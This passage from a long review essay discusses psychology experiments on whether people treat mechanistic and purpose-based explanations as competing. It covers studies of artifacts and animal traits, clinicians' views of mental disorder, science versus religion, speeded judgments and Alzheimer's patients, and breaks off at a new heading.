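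A function might already imply natural selection, which would make further detail about selection redundant. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore repeated the comparison with mechanisms that no function implies, involving a gene, a protein and an enzyme. The preference for more detail fell from 0.92 when the explanation didn't include a function to 0.02 when it did.

The function reduced the weight that people gave to the mechanism, which is a kind of competition, but in the opposite direction from Heussen's. It is a narrow kind, because the instructions told people to assume that the explanations were true. Nobody could say that the gene was less likely to be involved because the paws were useful.

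Two further experiments tested whether people were really judging fit. In one, 161 adults compared explanations as before, and most of them saw functions that fitted well or badly. Large paws, for example, suit balancing on rocks but are not much help in detecting predators. People preferred the explanation with the better fit, and their ratings of fit predicted their preferences better than did their ratings of how good the trait was or how important its function was for survival, reproduction or finding a mate.

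In the other experiment, 141 adults read about meaningless traits such as "dorastic mintels". Ratings of fit still predicted preferences, even though nobody could know what a dorastic mintel is suited to. To check whether participants were imagining traits of their own, Liquin and Lombrozo shuffled the fit ratings among participants who had judged the same trait and function. The shuffled ratings still predicted preferences for real traits, so people largely agreed about which traits fitted which functions. The link disappeared for meaningless traits, as it would if each person had imagined something different.

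Good fit can make a false purpose convincing. In the fifth experiment, 171 adults judged statements as true or false, including 30 that gave purposes scientists reject, such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". People accepted 52 percent of these 30 statements. Each extra point of fit on a 7-point scale multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 1.6 when people had to answer within about four seconds, and by about 2.1 when they had no time limit. Time pressure raised acceptance without changing the later ratings of fit, which suggests that people did not rate the fit as good simply because they had already accepted the explanation.

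People who know how something came about should sometimes reject a purpose even when it fits well. Earthworm tunnels are well suited to letting air into the soil, but according to Liquin and Lombrozo, worms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun, and airing the soil is a lucky consequence. They argue that such causal knowledge stops people from inferring a purpose from good fit, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Lombrozo and Carey's accident stories. Sally's enlarged caves echo equally well whether she enlarges them for the echoes or by accident, but acceptance of the purpose-based explanation drops from 86 percent in the first case to 17 percent in the second. However, the students learned the history and the function together, so this result does not show whether learning the history later would make people give up a purpose they already believe in.

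### Do people prefer the lowest-level cause?

A mechanism could perhaps displace a purpose-based explanation without suggesting a different history, if people think that the most detailed physical cause produces the whole effect. This is roughly Kim's view of causes. Blanchard and colleagues tested whether lay people share it, using causes at two levels. Participants imagined studying "yorgis", plants on a fictional planet that give lizards arteritis, a condition in which the arteries have small tears. Some read that all yorgis consist of "alpha-molecules", which are heavy and bump against the artery walls. Others read that some yorgis consist of alpha-molecules and some of sharp "beta-molecules", which damage arteries in a different way. A lizard then eats a yorgi made of alpha-molecules and gets arteritis. The question was whether the plant caused this because it is a yorgi or because it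 is made of alpha-molecules.

In the first experiment, 68 people had to pick one answer. Most people picked the molecules when all yorgis had the same molecules. People showed no clear preference in the other case, in which being a yorgi can't be the same thing as having any one kind of molecule. Kim's argument applies to this second case.

In the second experiment, 322 people had the option of saying that both answers were true. Between 60 and 91 percent did so, depending on the version of the story and the wording. It hardly mattered whether the question asked what "caused" the arteritis, what "made the difference" to it or what "physically produced" it. Most people did not treat the two answers as competing when they could choose both, although the earlier forced choice had made them appear to favor the molecules over the alternative.

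In a third experiment, people did exclude the higher-level cause in one case. Arteritis could take two forms, with alpha-molecules stretching the artery walls and beta-molecules making tiny holes in them. Blanchard and colleagues asked 218 people why a lizard had arteritis and why it had tiny holes. When only some yorgis made holes, between 62 and 73 percent said that the holes were due to the molecules and not to the plant's being a yorgi. This is sensible, because eating a yorgi is not enough to produce holes. For the arteritis, which any yorgi produces, the most common answer was still that both explanations were true.

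Being a yorgi is not a purpose, so these experiments bear on functional explanations only by analogy. But they do count against the idea that a physical cause automatically displaces higher-level explanations. They also suggest that a physical cause might displace a purpose when someone asks about a detail the purpose doesn't explain. An alarm clock's purpose of waking its owner explains why it makes a noise, but not why it buzzes rather than rings. The circuit explains the buzz, just as the molecules explained the holes.

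### What a low rating means

As with the watch and the hammer, someone who rates a purpose lower after reading about a mechanism may still fully accept the purpose and only think that the mechanism answers the question better.

Asking people to accept or reject an explanation doesn't solve the problem. Lombrozo and Carey told students to accept an answer if it was true *and* addressed the question, so a student who rejected one may have thought it was false or thought it didn't address the question. They learned more only by asking separately what would have happened if the feature had not been useful. Only students who had accepted the answer rated how satisfying it was. The ratings therefore measure how much people liked a purpose they already endorsed, and the averages for different stories come from different sets of students. For the stories about accidents, the average satisfaction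 with the purpose comes from six people.

Comparisons also can't show which explanation people changed their minds about, because they use a single scale running from one explanation to the other. When a function weakened the preference for a detailed mechanism in Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments, people may have thought less of the detailed explanation or more of the short one. They might even have liked both better than before.

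Having people write their own explanations avoids suggesting answers to them, but omissions are hard to interpret because people leave out explanations that they would accept if someone offered them. In *Explanation by essence*, Rose and Nichols asked people what explains the characteristic features of bees, skunks, can openers and so on. For both animals and artifacts, 79 percent of answers gave only a purpose, and none gave both a purpose and an underlying cause. In their next experiment, they asked why some chicks in a litter of herons have larger beaks than others, along with similar questions about other animals, and 62 percent of answers gave only a cause, usually genes or DNA. When the questions were about differences between species, such as why herons have larger beaks than robins, 79 percent gave only a purpose. Separate groups answered the two kinds of question, but it is very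 unlikely that only one group had heard of genes, so the purpose-only answers don't show that people reject genetic causes.

A drop in the judged probability of a purpose would show discounting in the strict sense, but Lombrozo and Carey, Liquin and Lombrozo, and Blanchard and colleagues did not ask for probabilities. The question about what Fred would otherwise have done came closest.

### Why only artifacts?

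Heussen's result may arise because people treat a designer's purpose as a rival cause. Someone who reads that a mug is blue because of a metal in its glaze may wonder whether anybody wanted a blue mug, or whether the potter just used the glaze at hand. Someone who reads that a gene causes a zebra's stripes has no such doubt if they assume that the gene spread because the stripes were useful. In Lombrozo and Carey's experiments, students stopped accepting a purpose for an artifact when its useful feature was an accident, but they did the same just as readily for caves and cats' ears. To explain why only artifacts are affected, we must also assume that people who don't know a feature's history are quicker to suspect that it is a by-product when it belongs to an artifact, which these experiments don't show.

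Some people believe that God designed living things, and in Liquin and Lombrozo's fifth experiment these people accepted more of the purposes that scientists reject. If designers' purposes are the ones people discount, as this account holds, these believers should also discount the functions of animals' traits.

Another possibility is that the mechanism seems like a fuller answer. Everyone knows what a mug's handle is for, so an explanation of how the handle got there may be the only one that tells people anything new. If so, people should be less satisfied with the purpose but believe it just as much. There is little sign of this in Lombrozo and Carey's study. Students who accepted the purpose a maker had in mind rated it 5.8 on average, against 5.3 for the mechanism listed beside it, and they were at least as satisfied with purposes for artifacts as with purposes for other things. But the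 stories had just told the students what the feature was good for, so the purpose was fresh in their minds. Liquin and Lombrozo found that functions make mechanistic detail matter less, but they tested this only on animals and left artifacts to later research.

The choice of items could also explain the result. In the sentences that Heussen and Hampton collected, the kind of property mattered as much as the kind of thing. People explained parts, such as handles and feathers, mostly by their purposes, for both artifacts and natural kinds. For surface features, such as color, they mostly gave causes for natural kinds and purposes for artifacts. A study with many surface features could therefore show a difference between artifacts and living things that would not appear in a study of parts. Answers also vary a great deal from item to item. When Rose and Nichols drew eight non-living natural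 kinds at random, 25 percent of answers gave only a cause, but for lead the figure was 48 percent.

Finding a drop for artifacts and none for living things is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the two results may not differ significantly. Liquin and Lombrozo found that a function significantly weakened the preference for detail when traits were real but not when they were meaningless. However, the difference between the two effects was not significant, and the researchers warn against reading much into it.

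The rival-cause account is the easiest to test. An experimenter could tell some people that the potter chose the glaze because it would make the mug blue. This should stop them from discounting the purpose if they had done so because the glaze suggested that the potter just used what was available, but not if they simply found the glaze a better answer.

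## Rating experiments on mental disorder and on science and religion

Heussen found that people give less weight to a functional explanation when they also have a mechanistic one, but only for artifacts. Psychologists have reported similar trade-offs between biological and psychological explanations of mental disorder, and between scientific and religious explanations of how the world began. Both pairs only partly resemble mechanism and purpose.

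A biological explanation of a mental disorder, such as an imbalance of brain chemicals, is mechanistic. A psychological explanation may cite a purpose, as when someone locks every window three times to keep burglars out, but it may instead cite a cause such as stress, a gloomy way of thinking or a difficult personality. A religious explanation cites an agent who could have purposes, but "God set the big bang in motion" gives only a first cause and doesn't say what the universe is for. Some religious explanations also contradict science, since the universe can't be both billions of years old and a few thousand. By contrast, a gene and the need for camouflage can both explain an animal's spots without contradiction.

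### Clinicians' ratings of biology and psychology

For *The Persistence of Mind-Brain Dualism in Psychiatric Reasoning About Clinical Scenarios* (2006), Miresco and Kirmayer sent questionnaires to the 270 psychiatrists and psychologists in a department at McGill University in Montreal, and analyzed 127 replies. Each clinician read three short stories about a man who goes bankrupt, catches HIV through risky sex or stabs his wife. In each story, the man has a narcissistic personality disorder, is addicted to heroin, or is in a manic episode set off by an antidepressant. In one, Dave, who has the personality disorder and wants to look rich and successful, bankrupts himself on expensive dinners with a chief executive and a membership at the executive's golf club.

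The clinicians rated from 1 to 7 how important neurobiological, psychological and social factors were in explaining what the man did. Although they could have given all three a 7, clinicians who rated biology high tended to rate psychology low, with correlations between −0.35 and −0.50 (−1 would make the two exact opposites, and 0 would mean no relation). Clinicians also tended to hold the man more responsible when they gave more weight to psychology and less responsible when they gave more weight to biology. Miresco and Kirmayer concluded that mental health professionals still reason as if mind and brain were separate.

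The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they look, because each one pools ratings of all three conditions. The clinicians rated mania as mostly biological and the personality disorder as mostly psychological, and this difference alone would produce a negative correlation, even if clinicians who gave more weight to biology in a particular case didn't give less to psychology. To test for that tradeoff, we would have to compare clinicians who read the same story.

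Mossman and Morse objected that the mania stories mentioned a clearly biological cause, while the personality disorder stories left the cause open. *Drs. Miresco and Kirmayer Reply* answers that the personality disorder stories also had a trigger, an encounter with another person, and that there is no evidence that its effects are less biological than a drug's. That may be true of the brain, but a clinician could still have had a good reason to give psychology less weight in the mania stories. A drug that makes people spend wildly is a rival cause of the spending, much as the tractors were a rival cause of the bare strip in the field.

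For heroin addiction, the clinicians' average ratings of biology and psychology were about equal, and neither was high. Miresco and Kirmayer think the clinicians wavered between two opposed views, because people who had combined the two should have rated both high. But the averages would be the same if some clinicians thought addiction was mainly biological and others thought it was mainly psychological.

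Ahn, Proctor and Flanagan (2009) asked clinicians to rate mental disorders themselves rather than stories about people. They again found that disorders rated high for biological causes were rated low for psychological and environmental ones. Schwarz, in *Problems and Prescriptions in Psychiatric Explanation*, a philosopher's study of this research, points out that the instructions repeated at almost every stage that the kinds of cause could overlap. When clinicians in a follow-up listed possible causes from memory, they named an average of 5.4 per disorder, many of very different kinds. They were also willing to call a disorder both strongly psychological and strongly social. So clinicians were not simply choosing one cause for each disorder, but they still treated biology differently from the other kinds when they rated how far each was the basis of a disorder.

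### Abstract and concrete descriptions

If biology and psychology were ends of a single scale, anything that raised one rating would lower the other. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2016) tested something close to this in *The influence of framing on clinicians' judgments of the biological basis* by changing only how behavior was described. They gave 74 clinicians the main symptoms of six disorders, worded either abstractly or as one person's case. For example, the abstract version described a disorder "characterized by loss of pleasure", while the concrete version described Dan, who no longer enjoys golf or long country drives. When the symptoms were worded abstractly, clinicians judged them more biological and less psychological, and expected medication to work better.

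Clinicians learn about brain chemistry from textbooks and about people from their clients, so their training might explain the result. Kim, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments*, therefore repeated the comparison with lay people. A separate group first judged that the two versions of each item matched well. In the first experiment, 43 people answered nine questions about each item on 7-point scales. Three questions covered biology (brain chemistry, brain structure and genes), three covered thinking style, emotions and desires, and personality, and three covered whether the person acted intentionally, was responsible and had control. Biology ratings averaged 5.37 for the abstract versions and 4.65 for the concrete ones. Ratings on the psychological questions averaged 3.70 for the abstract versions and 4.80 for the concrete ones.

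People who answer both sets of questions on one page may feel they should answer them in opposite ways. In two further experiments, each person therefore answered only one of the three sets. One experiment used the same disorders, and the other used everyday behaviors, such as staying calm in a competition, drinking too much or having a great memory for names. In another experiment, 40 people rated how well medication and psychotherapy would work for the disorders, on separate 9-point scales.

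| What people rated | Abstract | Concrete |
|---|---|---|
| Disorders: biology | 5.31 | 4.67 |
| Disorders: thinking style, emotions, personality | 4.55 | 5.08 |
| Disorders: intention, responsibility, control | 2.52 | 3.83 |
| Everyday behavior: biology | 5.29 | 4.57 |
| Everyday behavior: thinking style, emotions, personality | 6.22 | 6.27 |
| Everyday behavior: intention, responsibility, control | 6.24 | 6.71 |
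| Disorders: medication will work | 5.71 | 5.22 |
| Disorders: psychotherapy will work | 6.57 | 6.66 |

The abstract versions of the everyday behaviors raised the ratings of biology even though they began with "Some people" or "Some men". The effect therefore does not require the words "This disorder", which began all the abstract versions of the disorders and may suggest a medical cause.

The two kinds of explanation did not always move in opposite directions, however. For everyday behavior, abstract wording raised ratings of biology by 0.72 points but barely lowered those of thinking style, emotions and personality. Expectations of medication rose, while those of psychotherapy stayed the same. Kim and colleagues attribute this to ratings of psychotherapy already being near their ceiling, though an average of about 6.6 out of 9 seems to leave some room. In both experiments, abstract wording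 lowered psychological ratings most on questions about intention, responsibility and control. These questions come closest to asking about a purpose, but they also ask about blame, and someone can blame a person less without changing their view of what that person was trying to do.

The experiments also do not show that one explanation pushed the other out. The participants received no information about causes, and the wording could have affected each rating separately. Abstract wording describes a lasting pattern, which suits causes that people regard as permanent, such as genes, while a story about Dan brings his feelings and intentions to mind. Kim and colleagues accept that believing the two explanations are inversely related could strengthen the effect, but point out that something else must first make one explanation stand out.

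### Schwarz's account of what kind of problem it is

In other studies, researchers have given people an explanation of a disorder and measured what they infer from it. According to Schwarz, people who learn of a genetic cause for alcohol or gambling problems expect medication to help more and psychotherapy to help less than people who learn of a non-genetic cause. An analysis of 28 experiments linked biological explanations to more pessimism about recovery. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) found that clinicians reported less empathy for patients whose symptoms had a biological explanation than for patients with a psychosocial one, even though biological explanations reduce blame, which might be expected to increase sympathy. Schwarz adds that empathy was also lower when clinicians read both explanations, as long as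 the biological one was more prominent.

To explain such findings, Schwarz imagines a friend who fails an exam on Hegel's *Science of Logic*. She can say she failed because the exam was all about Hegel or because she hadn't studied him. Both are true, and each matters only because of the other. But if she blames the exam, the natural response is to complain to the department, and if she blames her preparation, it is to study. Schwarz concludes that an explanation conveys both information about causes and a view of what went wrong and what should have happened, and calls this the normative model.

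People easily accept that an outcome has many causes, but find it much harder to think that it has two "real" problems. If Sally is depressed because of a neurotransmitter imbalance, her real problem seems to be her neurotransmitters, and talking to a therapist may seem to treat only the symptoms. If she is depressed because she ruminates, medication may seem to do the same. This would explain how clinicians can list five causes of a disorder and still rate biology and psychology as if they competed. People could fully believe both explanations but treat them as competing accounts of what needs fixing.

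The simplest alternative is that people who hear an explanation learn only what caused the disorder. Schwarz replies that they infer much more. Having a biological cause doesn't make a condition hard to recover from, and most people assume that ordinary moods have biological causes too. Another account adds a hidden belief, either that mind and body are separate or that each disorder has one underlying essence. The evidence for such beliefs is thin. Ahn and colleagues, in *Beliefs About Essences and the Reality of Mental Disorders* (2006), found that clinicians were less likely than novices to think that getting rid of a mental disorder requires removing a shared underlying cause. In the 2017 experiments on wording, people who agreed more with statements such as "the mind and the brain are two totally separate things" did not reliably show a larger effect, and in one experiment they showed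 a smaller one.

But accounts based on causal beliefs can explain pessimism about biological disorders with simpler assumptions. Many people think of genes and brain chemistry as fixed, which gives them a reason to expect slow recovery. Schwarz instead traces the pessimism to unfamiliarity, because few people know how a neurotransmitter problem would be corrected. Both accounts predict little pessimism about a disorder caused by an infection with a familiar cure, if people worry only about causes they think are fixed or unfamiliar. A disorder involving a rare brain chemical that people know is easily changed would be a better test, since only unfamiliarity would then give them a reason for pessimism.

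The findings on treatment also pose a problem for the normative model. Schwarz grants that a cheat sheet would have got the friend through her exam, but denies that it would have solved the real problem. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks depression is a biological problem could call therapy a stopgap and still expect it to relieve the symptoms. But people say that therapy will be less *effective*. That is a prediction, and a changed belief about causes explains it at least as well as the normative model does. Schwarz can reply that people take "effective" to mean "a real solution". An experimenter could check by telling people that therapy relieves a biologically caused depression as well as medication does, but without correcting the brain chemistry. If they still prefer medication because it deals with the real problem, beliefs about what works don't fully explain their preference.

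### God and the big bang

Preston and Epley (2009), in *Science and God*, varied the strength of one explanation and measured the reaction to another. In their first experiment, 129 people read short accounts of the big bang and of a theory about how life began. Some read that these theories explained the data well, and others that they raised more questions than they answered. Everyone then sorted words such as "awful" as positive or negative. Before each word, "God", "science" or a neutral word flashed up for 15 milliseconds. Sorting positive words faster after "God" counted as a favorable automatic reaction to God. People who had read that the theories were weak reacted less favorably to science and more favorably to God.

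In the second experiment, each of 27 students listed either six things that God can explain or six things that can explain or influence God. Those who listed things God can explain reacted more favorably to God and less favorably to science.

The measure was separate for God and for science, so a gain for one didn't have to be a loss for the other. But it measured a quick liking for a word, which is not the same as belief. After reading that the big bang theory is in trouble, a student may like the word "God" more without thinking it more likely that God made the universe. The second experiment was also very small. Preston, Ritter and Hepler later reported a similar opposition between neuroscience and belief in the soul. Their work is closer to a test of belief, but it doesn't repeat the original experiments.

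Davoodi and Lombrozo, in *Scientific and Religious Explanations, Together and Apart*, start from explanations that combine science and religion. They collected 358 answers from American adults to questions such as "Why do we die?" and "How did the universe come to exist?", and asked more than 600 other people to classify them. About 53 percent of the classifications were scientific, 25 percent religious, 10 percent both and 12 percent neither. One answer that combined the two was that "God booted up the system" and the fundamental forces then loaded. Some combined answers describe how God and nature work together. Others only list scientific and religious explanations side by side, or use them for different subjects, such as biology for the body's decay and religion for where the soul goes.

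Davoodi and Lombrozo propose that people value both scientific and religious explanations because each does some jobs better than the other. They call this partial functional differentiation, with "functional" referring to what an explanation does for the person who accepts it. In their main test, people read a scientific or a religious explanation of how the universe came to exist and rated how strongly they agreed that it was true. They then rated its epistemic merits, such as being logical and based on evidence, and its non-epistemic merits, such as being comforting or telling them something important about who they are. At equal levels of agreement, people rated scientific explanations higher on evidence and logic, and religious ones higher on comfort and personal meaning. The differentiation was only partial because people who agreed more with either kind of explanation rated it higher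 on both kinds of merit.

In another study, Davoodi and Lombrozo asked people for explanations with particular merits. People gave more scientific answers when asked for explanations that were logical and based on evidence, and more religious answers when asked for comforting ones. The instructions are unlikely to have changed anyone's beliefs about the universe, so people were probably choosing explanations that suited the request.

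These studies don't contradict Preston and Epley's, which also covered the origin of the universe, because Davoodi and Lombrozo did not make one explanation look weaker and measure the effect on the other. Participants in their test of merits also didn't rate a combined explanation, so the claim that people who accept both explanations will prefer the two together remains a prediction.

Other experiments they review suggest when religious and scientific explanations compete. After thinking about a situation they couldn't control, people in a fairly secular sample were more likely to prefer intelligent design to evolution, but only if the account of evolution stressed chance rather than orderly processes. In another study, thoughts of death made people more inclined to reject evolution or accept intelligent design, unless they had read a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan about finding meaning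 in nature. In both cases, people turned to the religious explanation when the scientific one lacked the order or meaning they wanted, and the effect disappeared when the scientific one provided it.

### Scales with two opposed ends

On a scale from "entirely biological" to "entirely psychological", a person who thinks both matter a great deal has to mark the middle, as does someone who thinks neither matters much. As with Liquin and Lombrozo's comparisons, a rating that moves away from psychology may only mean that the person now gives more weight to biology.

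The wording experiments show how asking people only to compare two options could mislead. On separate scales, people expected psychotherapy to work about equally well for abstract and concrete descriptions, but its lead over medication shrank from 1.44 points to 0.86 because they expected more from medication. If Kim and colleagues had asked only which treatment would work better, and by how much, people would have seemed to expect less from psychotherapy. The forced choice in Blanchard and colleagues' first experiment on fictional plants hid agreement in a similar way, and a survey about human origins can do the same. In a 2014 Gallup poll, 31 percent of American adults said that humans developed over millions of years with God guiding the process. A choice between evolution and God would have given them no option that matched their view.

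None of the main studies of mental disorder used such a scale, so it can't have caused the negative correlations they report. But separate scales don't entirely remove the problem. Miresco and Kirmayer asked how *important* each kind of factor was, and some people may understand importance as a share of the total, so that rating biology higher means rating everything else lower. The ratings of psychological and social factors rose and fell together, but people may still have been thinking in shares if they decided on biology's share first and then divided the rest between the other two. Asking whether a behavior has a genetic basis, as Kim and colleagues did, is safer, since answering yes doesn't imply that other causes matter less.

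In studies that Davoodi and Lombrozo cite, more religious adults in the United States and China tend to see less value in science, while adults in Iran regard religious values as compatible with the value of science, however religious they are. Rating scales alone would not produce a conflict in only some countries, which suggests that competition is not just a product of how researchers ask.

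## Speeded judgments, memory loss and the persistence of purpose explanations

Most educated adults know that rain forms when water vapor condenses, and would deny that it exists so that plants can grow. The purpose explanation may no longer appeal to them at all, or they may still find it tempting and reject it each time because they know better. To find out which, psychologists have tested adults who must answer before they have time to think it over, and adults whose memory is failing.

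The idea that adults are still tempted to explain things by their purpose comes from research on children. Lombrozo and Carey recount that young American and British children say lions are for going in the zoo and clouds are for raining. Kelemen called this readiness to find a purpose in almost anything "promiscuous teleology". In one of her tasks, children decide whether a rock is pointy because little bits of stuff piled up on it or because the point keeps animals from sitting on it. Children chose purpose explanations for rocks and tigers as well as for artifacts, while adults chose them only for artifacts and parts of living things.

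Kelemen (1999) also tested whether learning a mechanism would change the children's minds. In a second study, she first described the physical process by which nonliving natural things form, without mentioning any purpose. Only the fourth graders moved away from purpose explanations. Few other experiments teach people a mechanism and then ask about a purpose. The mechanism in this one may not have competed much with purposes, though, because bits of stuff could pile up into a rock of any shape. A child can accept that process and still wonder why this rock is pointy.

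Adults differ from young children in schooling as well as age. To separate the two, Casler and Kelemen (2008), in *Developmental Continuity in Teleo-Functional Explanation*, tested Romani adults in Romania with and without schooling. One question was whether sand is grainy because bits of shell got mixed into it or so that the wind won't scatter it. De Smedt and De Cruz (2020) report in *Is intuitive teleological reasoning promiscuous?* that people with more years of school accepted fewer purposes for nonliving natural things. Growing up is therefore not enough to make people selective about purposes. But besides mechanisms, students also learn what kind of answer an educated person should give, and people who stay in school longer may differ in other ways from those who leave.

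### Answers under time pressure

Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The Human Function Compunction*, asked undergraduates to judge statements as good or bad explanations. Some students had very little time for each statement, some had a little more, and some had as long as they liked. The test statements gave purposes that scientists reject, such as "the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life". Others were controls, including false statements about causes, such as "hills form because floodwater freezes". Hurried students accepted more of the unscientific purposes but made no more mistakes on the controls.

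According to Rottman et al. (2017), researchers use time pressure because it interrupts careful thinking and makes it harder to hold back a first response. Hurried answers should therefore show what people are inclined to think before they check it.

Physical scientists should be the people least likely to accept purpose-based explanations of nature, since they know the relevant mechanisms and openly reject purposes in nature. In *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013) tested physicists, chemists and geologists, along with undergraduates and people from the Boston area. They asked participants to judge statements such as "germs mutate in order to become drug resistant" and "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". A typical false control statement was "zebras have black stripes because they eat coal". The scientists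 accepted fewer unscientific purpose explanations than the students did, but both groups accepted more when they had to answer quickly. Time pressure did not change the scientists' answers to the control statements in the same way.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston concluded that people explain things by purpose by default, and that education masks this tendency without removing it. On this account, a geologist who reads that trees make oxygen for animals is somewhat inclined to agree, and needs a moment to resist.

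Another of their results makes it less clear whether knowing mechanisms keeps people from accepting purpose explanations. In a follow-up study, humanities professors also accepted more of these explanations under time pressure, and according to the British Psychological Society, they accepted no more of them than the physical scientists did. If knowing mechanisms were what mattered, the scientists should have accepted fewer. The researchers wrote that scientific training "does no more to ameliorate their unwarranted teleological ideas than an extended humanities education". Perhaps everyone with a doctorate knows enough school science to reject these statements, and further knowledge adds nothing. Or long education may make people read statements more critically, regardless of what they know about mechanisms.

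### Patients with Alzheimer's disease

Alzheimer's disease damages memory for facts as well as for events, so a patient may forget how rain or mountains form. Lombrozo and Zaitchik (2006), in *Teleological Explanation in Alzheimer's Disease*, predicted that patients would accept purpose-based explanations more often than healthy adults. They interviewed 17 patients, 12 healthy people of about the same age and 12 young adults. Each person heard ten "why" questions, each with one mechanistic and one purpose-based answer, and said which answer they preferred. Asked why the sun is so bright, they chose between "because the chemical reactions on the sun produce light" and "so that animals and plants have enough light to survive".

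Four of the questions were about things that usually have purposes, such as cars and eyes, and the other six were about things like trees and mountains. Participants overall preferred purpose explanations more often for the first kind, but the difference was smaller among the patients, who chose purpose explanations unusually often for things like trees and mountains.

The patients might simply have been guessing. A person who guessed on all six questions about things like mountains would choose the purpose three times on average, which could easily be more often than a healthy adult does. Lombrozo and Zaitchik replied that the patients' answers about cars and eyes differed significantly from chance. This shows that the patients understood the task, but they could still have been guessing about mountains, because someone can remember what eyes are for and have no idea why there are mountains.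 Lombrozo and Zaitchik allowed for something close to this when they wrote that the patients had either a real preference or "ambivalence".

In the full study, *Inferring design*, Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik (2007) drew a stronger conclusion, that the patients systematically preferred purpose-based explanations and that a tendency to see the world in terms of functions lasts throughout life. Patients were more likely than healthy older adults to judge a false purpose acceptable and to prefer it to the mechanism. The acceptability judgments matter for the question of competition because calling an explanation acceptable comes closer to endorsing it than preferring it does. A patient who chooses "so that plants and animals have water for drinking and growing" over an answer about condensation may only be choosing the more familiar words.

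The patients did not seem to be thinking of a designer. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Mind of a Creationist*, they were no more likely than healthy adults to choose God when asked whether God or a process such as evolution was behind the order in nature. Kelemen had found that children tend to name a creator for the same things they explain by a purpose, which supports her view that purpose explanations grow out of reasoning about people. The patients' answers fit Keil's rival view better. But people repeat their beliefs about God throughout their lives, so patients may remember them even after forgetting what they learned about clouds.

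These results don't show whether the patients had always preferred purpose explanations. They may have had this preference since childhood, with knowledge of mechanisms suppressing it until the disease destroyed that knowledge. Or they may have worked out a purpose on the spot, because they needed an answer and could easily see that rain is useful to plants. De Smedt and De Cruz describe purposes as explanations people turn to when they have no other. Both accounts predict that people who lose a mechanistic explanation will give purpose explanations, but only the first implies that a healthy adult who knows about condensation is still suppressing one.

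### How two theories can coexist in one mind

In *Bundles of Contradiction*, Shtulman and Lombrozo (2016) argue that people who learn a scientific theory often keep their earlier theory, even though the two contradict each other. They call this explanatory coexistence. Psychologists had usually assumed that learning science transforms or replaces a child's original theory.

Much of the evidence from Shtulman and colleagues comes from speeded tests that have nothing to do with purpose. Shtulman and Valcarcel (2012) asked college-educated adults to judge as quickly as possible whether statements were true. Some were intuitive and true, such as "the moon revolves around the Earth", while others were intuitive but false, such as "the sun revolves around the Earth". People were slower and less accurate when intuition and science disagreed, and this held in all ten areas tested, including fractions,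 germs, heat and waves. Science professors were more accurate than students on the counterintuitive statements but no faster. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2024) describes the same pattern for statements such as "bubbles have weight".

Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that people suppress the older theory. Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein (2007) showed people films of two falling balls of different sizes. Some participants correctly judged it natural for the balls to fall at the same rate and unnatural for the larger ball to fall faster, but watching the films still increased activity in a brain area associated with detecting conflict. Shtulman and Lombrozo admit that evidence of this kind is indirect, because a slow answer could also come from a conflict within a single theory. They give more weight to the studies of Alzheimer's patients,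 who openly endorse ideas that healthy adults reveal only by hesitating. In another of these studies, many patients said the sun is alive and plants are not.

Shtulman and Lombrozo consider several reasons why an old theory might survive. Learners may not have finished learning the new one, but this doesn't explain why biologists and physicists with long careers make the same mistakes when they answer quickly. The old theory may be a useless leftover of abilities infants are born with, but infants don't know about planets or inheritance. Or it may belong to a fast, automatic kind of thinking that instruction can't reach. They reply that many intuitive theories are as orderly as those of Aristotle or Lamarck, and are more than a set of quick associations.

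They prefer the explanation that purpose-based reasoning persists because it is still useful. To explain a giraffe's long neck by natural selection, people must ask what necks its ancestors had, how these affected survival, and how much extra energy a longer neck required. A purpose-based explanation only requires them to see what a long neck is good for. This quicker method often leads to much the same answer, so people have reason to keep using it.

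This works better for giraffes than for rain. Knowing that plants need rain is useful, but believing that rain exists *for* plants doesn't help anyone grow them. People could keep the useful fact without the false explanation, and a hurried reader who sees the fact in a statement may agree with the whole statement.

The coexistence view also weakens the case that purpose-based and mechanistic explanations naturally compete. Many of the intuitive theories that slow people down are themselves mechanistic, such as the belief that a thrown ball carries a force inside it that gradually runs out. The conflict therefore seems to be between what people believed early and what they learned later, and it involves purposes when the early belief was purpose-based.

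### Other reasons to agree in a hurry

Time pressure may make people more likely to agree with any statement. The controls in the speeded experiments rule out the simplest version of this explanation, because time pressure did not make people accept that zebras eat coal. But that statement is absurd, while the statement about trees is partly true, since trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it. Someone who has three or four seconds to answer and agrees with whatever sounds roughly right will accept the statement about trees and reject the one about zebras, even without favoring purpose-based explanations. A fairer control would be a false mechanistic explanation with true parts, such as that the sea is salty because fish release salt.

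The wording is also ambiguous. "So that" usually introduces a purpose, but a quick reader can take "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" to mean only that animals can breathe as a result, which is true. Liquin and Lombrozo's finding that good fit makes a false purpose more convincing could therefore reflect either a real preference for purpose explanations or this looser reading.

Alternatively, some people may accept the statements because they believe them. According to Patheos' *Under pressure, even scientists say things exist for a purpose* (2012), in every group Kelemen, Rottman and Seston tested, people who believed strongly in God or saw Nature as powerful accepted more of the purposes. Someone who thinks the Earth looks after its inhabitants has a reason to say that trees make oxygen for animals, and will still have that reason with more time. This would explain why some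 people accept more purposes than others, but not why the same kinds of people accept more in a hurry, unless they hold such beliefs and prefer not to express them when they have time to remember what scientists say.

Rottman et al. ran the test in China, where fewer people are religious because of decades of official atheism. According to De Smedt and De Cruz, Chinese adults also accepted purpose-based statements, such as the claim that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light, and accepted more of them under time pressure. Belief in God is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. The results are weaker evidence on whether people accept these statements because they think of nature as a power that keeps things in balance, since an atheist can believe that too.

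Participants in the Alzheimer's studies answered "why" questions, which can be requests for either a mechanism or a function, as Lombrozo (2009) notes in *Explanation and categorization*. The speeded judgments avoid this ambiguity. In the Alzheimer's studies, however, healthy adults heard the same questions as patients, so the ambiguity could explain the difference between the groups only if patients more often took the questions to be about purpose.

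### Purposes that are true

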